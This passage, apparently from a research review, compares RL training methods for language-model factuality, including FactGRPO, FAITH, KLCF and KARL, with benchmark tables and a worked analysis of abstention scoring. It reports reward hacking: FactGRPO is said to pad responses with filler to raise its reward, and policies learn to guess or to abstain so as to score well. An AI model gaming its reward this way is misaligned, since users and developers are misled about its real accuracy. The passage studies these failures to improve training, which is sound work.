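| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 5.3% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| FAITH | 4.9% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 18.6% |

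No method was significantly more accurate than the untrained model on either test. Changing the grader altered up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA and shifted most scores more than training with FLAME, FactAlign or KnowRL did. The large drops for FactGRPO and FAITH appeared with both graders.

The most worrying change is the rise in wrong answers, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The untrained model gave wrong answers to 15% of the SimpleQA questions, FactGRPO to 53% and FAITH to 95%. Both trained policies got slightly more answers right, but only because they guessed far more often. FactGRPO's drop in accuracy on TruthfulQA is less bad than it looks, because the policy declined 37% of those questions and its share of wrong answers fell from 48% to 40%.

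These changes came mainly from the fine-tuning on example responses that each method does before training on its reward. When the study tested the models after this fine-tuning, FactGRPO already scored 23.6% on TruthfulQA and FAITH scored 16.5%. Training on the reward then moved accuracy by at most 0.7 points on any short-answer test. FAITH's examples were the short answers from question sets, which taught the model to answer in a word or two, and it wrote about three words when asked for a biography.

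The results for long responses were similar. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4% against 35.1% for the untrained model, but its responses averaged 0.4 supported claims. After the researchers removed irrelevant claims, FactGRPO scored slightly but significantly higher on F1@K for biographies (0.342 against 0.325). That was the only significant gain apart from what FAITH gained with its one-line answers.

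The study describes FactGRPO as hacking its reward with filler. The reward does give a policy an incentive to add filler, but the rerun policy didn't clearly add more than the untrained model. Removing irrelevant claims took away an average of 1.1 supported claims per biography from FactGRPO and 1.4 from the untrained model. On general instructions, the averages were 4.4 and 4.0. Chen and colleagues' own experiments, in which win rates fell, are better evidence that a policy learns to add filler when it trains for long enough.

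### Rewards that disagree with one another

All five methods aim at factuality, but their rewards did not always agree on which responses were better. The researchers scored the policies' responses with every method's reward, leaving out FAITH's very short ones. FLAME's reward rated the untrained model's responses above those of the policy trained with FLAME. The rewards from KnowRL and FAITH rated FLAME's responses above the untrained model's, although none of the benchmarks did. FactGRPO's reward gave every other policy −1 because none of them used its required format.

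Part of this disagreement comes from using rewards outside their intended setting. For example, KnowRL and FAITH designed theirs for short questions with known answers. Still, a developer who picked a reward because its name mentions factuality could end up training for length, brevity or format.

The measurements are uncertain too. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. As a training reward, it would therefore penalise many true claims, probably those with little coverage on the web. Only 55% of the removals made by the filter for irrelevant claims were confirmed, so the automatic counts of filler may be considerably too high.

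Checking the biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for every policy that wrote at length. It also moved FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it. Finding no gains on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the methods produce none.

### Rewarding what the policy already knows

Training on a reward seems to be better at changing which facts a policy states than at teaching it new ones. Two recent methods therefore try to limit the policy to facts it has already learned.

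Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, do this for long responses with a method called KLCF. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the base model, extract the claims and check them against Wikipedia. The supported claims become a checklist for that prompt. The supported and refuted claims also train a small reward model to score how likely a claim is to be true. During training, no further searches are needed. The reward combines the following:

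- Recall is the share of the checklist that the response states correctly.
- Checklist precision is the share of checklist items the response gets right, out of those it mentions.
- Truthfulness is the reward model's average score over all claims in the response.

Suppose the checklist for the Boardwalk question has four facts, and the response gets three right but wrongly says Noel Gallagher played guitar. Recall and checklist precision are both 75%. A response that names only Oasis has 100% precision but only 25% recall, so rewarding recall encourages the policy to say more.

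The truthfulness model resembles the conservative reward model of Kang and colleagues because it learns from the base model's own claims, including false ones. But KLCF drops claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. The truthfulness model's training data therefore contains few of the most obscure claims, and the model may not learn to give them low scores.

These results are for Qwen2.5-14B, with LongWiki and LongFact as two sets of prompts for long answers:

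| Reward | FActScore | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 66.1% | 43.5% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |
| Both, with half the weight on truthfulness | 61.2% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |

With the truthfulness reward alone, the policy became much more precise by leaving out nearly half of what it had covered before. The checklist alone hardly changed precision. Combining the two improved precision by about 12 points without reducing coverage. Because the method needs no searches during training, scoring a response took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore.

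Filler can still raise the truthfulness score, because claims like "Manchester is a city in England" are easy to recognise as true. Filler earns no credit on the checklist, and KLCF also penalises excessive length, so the incentive to add it should be weaker than in FactGRPO.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses short questions with an answer key. A common training rule scores answers as the AA-Omniscience Index does (+1 if right, 0 for "I don't know", −1 if wrong). Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining always scores above the group's average. The policy abstains more and more until every response in a group is "I don't know". All the scores are then equal, the extreme case of low reward variance, and learning stops.

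KARL changes the value of "I don't know" according to what the policy manages in the same group. If at least one response is right, abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, abstaining scores +1. Here are the scores relative to the group average for two groups of eight responses:

| Group | Response | Common rule | KARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct | Oasis (1 response) | +1.375 | +1.75 |
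| | Wrong band (4) | −0.625 | −0.25 |
| | "I don't know" (3) | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| None correct | Wrong band (5) | −0.375 | −0.75 |
| | "I don't know" (3) | +0.625 | +1.25 |

To keep the policy from abstaining too early, Gao and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a simpler rule that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. In the second, all questions use KARL's rule. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries:

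| Training | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Common rule | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL cut wrong answers by more than two thirds and still answered more questions correctly than the untrained model. Compared with the common rule, it raised the share of correct answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 5.2 points. That is a net benefit if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good, but a net loss in a field such as medicine, where a wrong answer may do far more harm.

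Some of this follows from the rule itself. If seven other responses to the same question all attempt an answer, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the policy's chance of being right is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the common rule. With groups of 16, this rule's threshold drops to about 13%, so group size, which developers may choose for computational reasons, also affects how much the policy guesses.

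Neither KLCF nor KARL is designed to teach the policy new facts, and they differ in which false beliefs they can correct. KLCF's truthfulness model assesses new claims without looking anything up. Checking against Wikipedia corrects the base model's mistakes only if they appeared in the sampled claims, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method could reinforce errors in the base model's knowledge. KARL's answer key catches every false answer to a training question, even one that a judge would also believe. But KARL needs questions with answer keys, and Gao and colleagues note that its three-way scoring is poorly suited to long responses.

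Even with a perfect key, training may not correct a false answer that the policy always gives. If all eight responses name The Smiths, KARL gives each of them −1, every score equals the group average, and the policy learns nothing from the question. The key can affect training only if at least one response names Oasis or says "I don't know". One of Gao and colleagues' experiments shows the same problem on a large scale. When they used only the simpler rule in the first stage, the policy stopped abstaining altogether, and the second stage never restored abstention because there were no "I don't know" responses left to reward.
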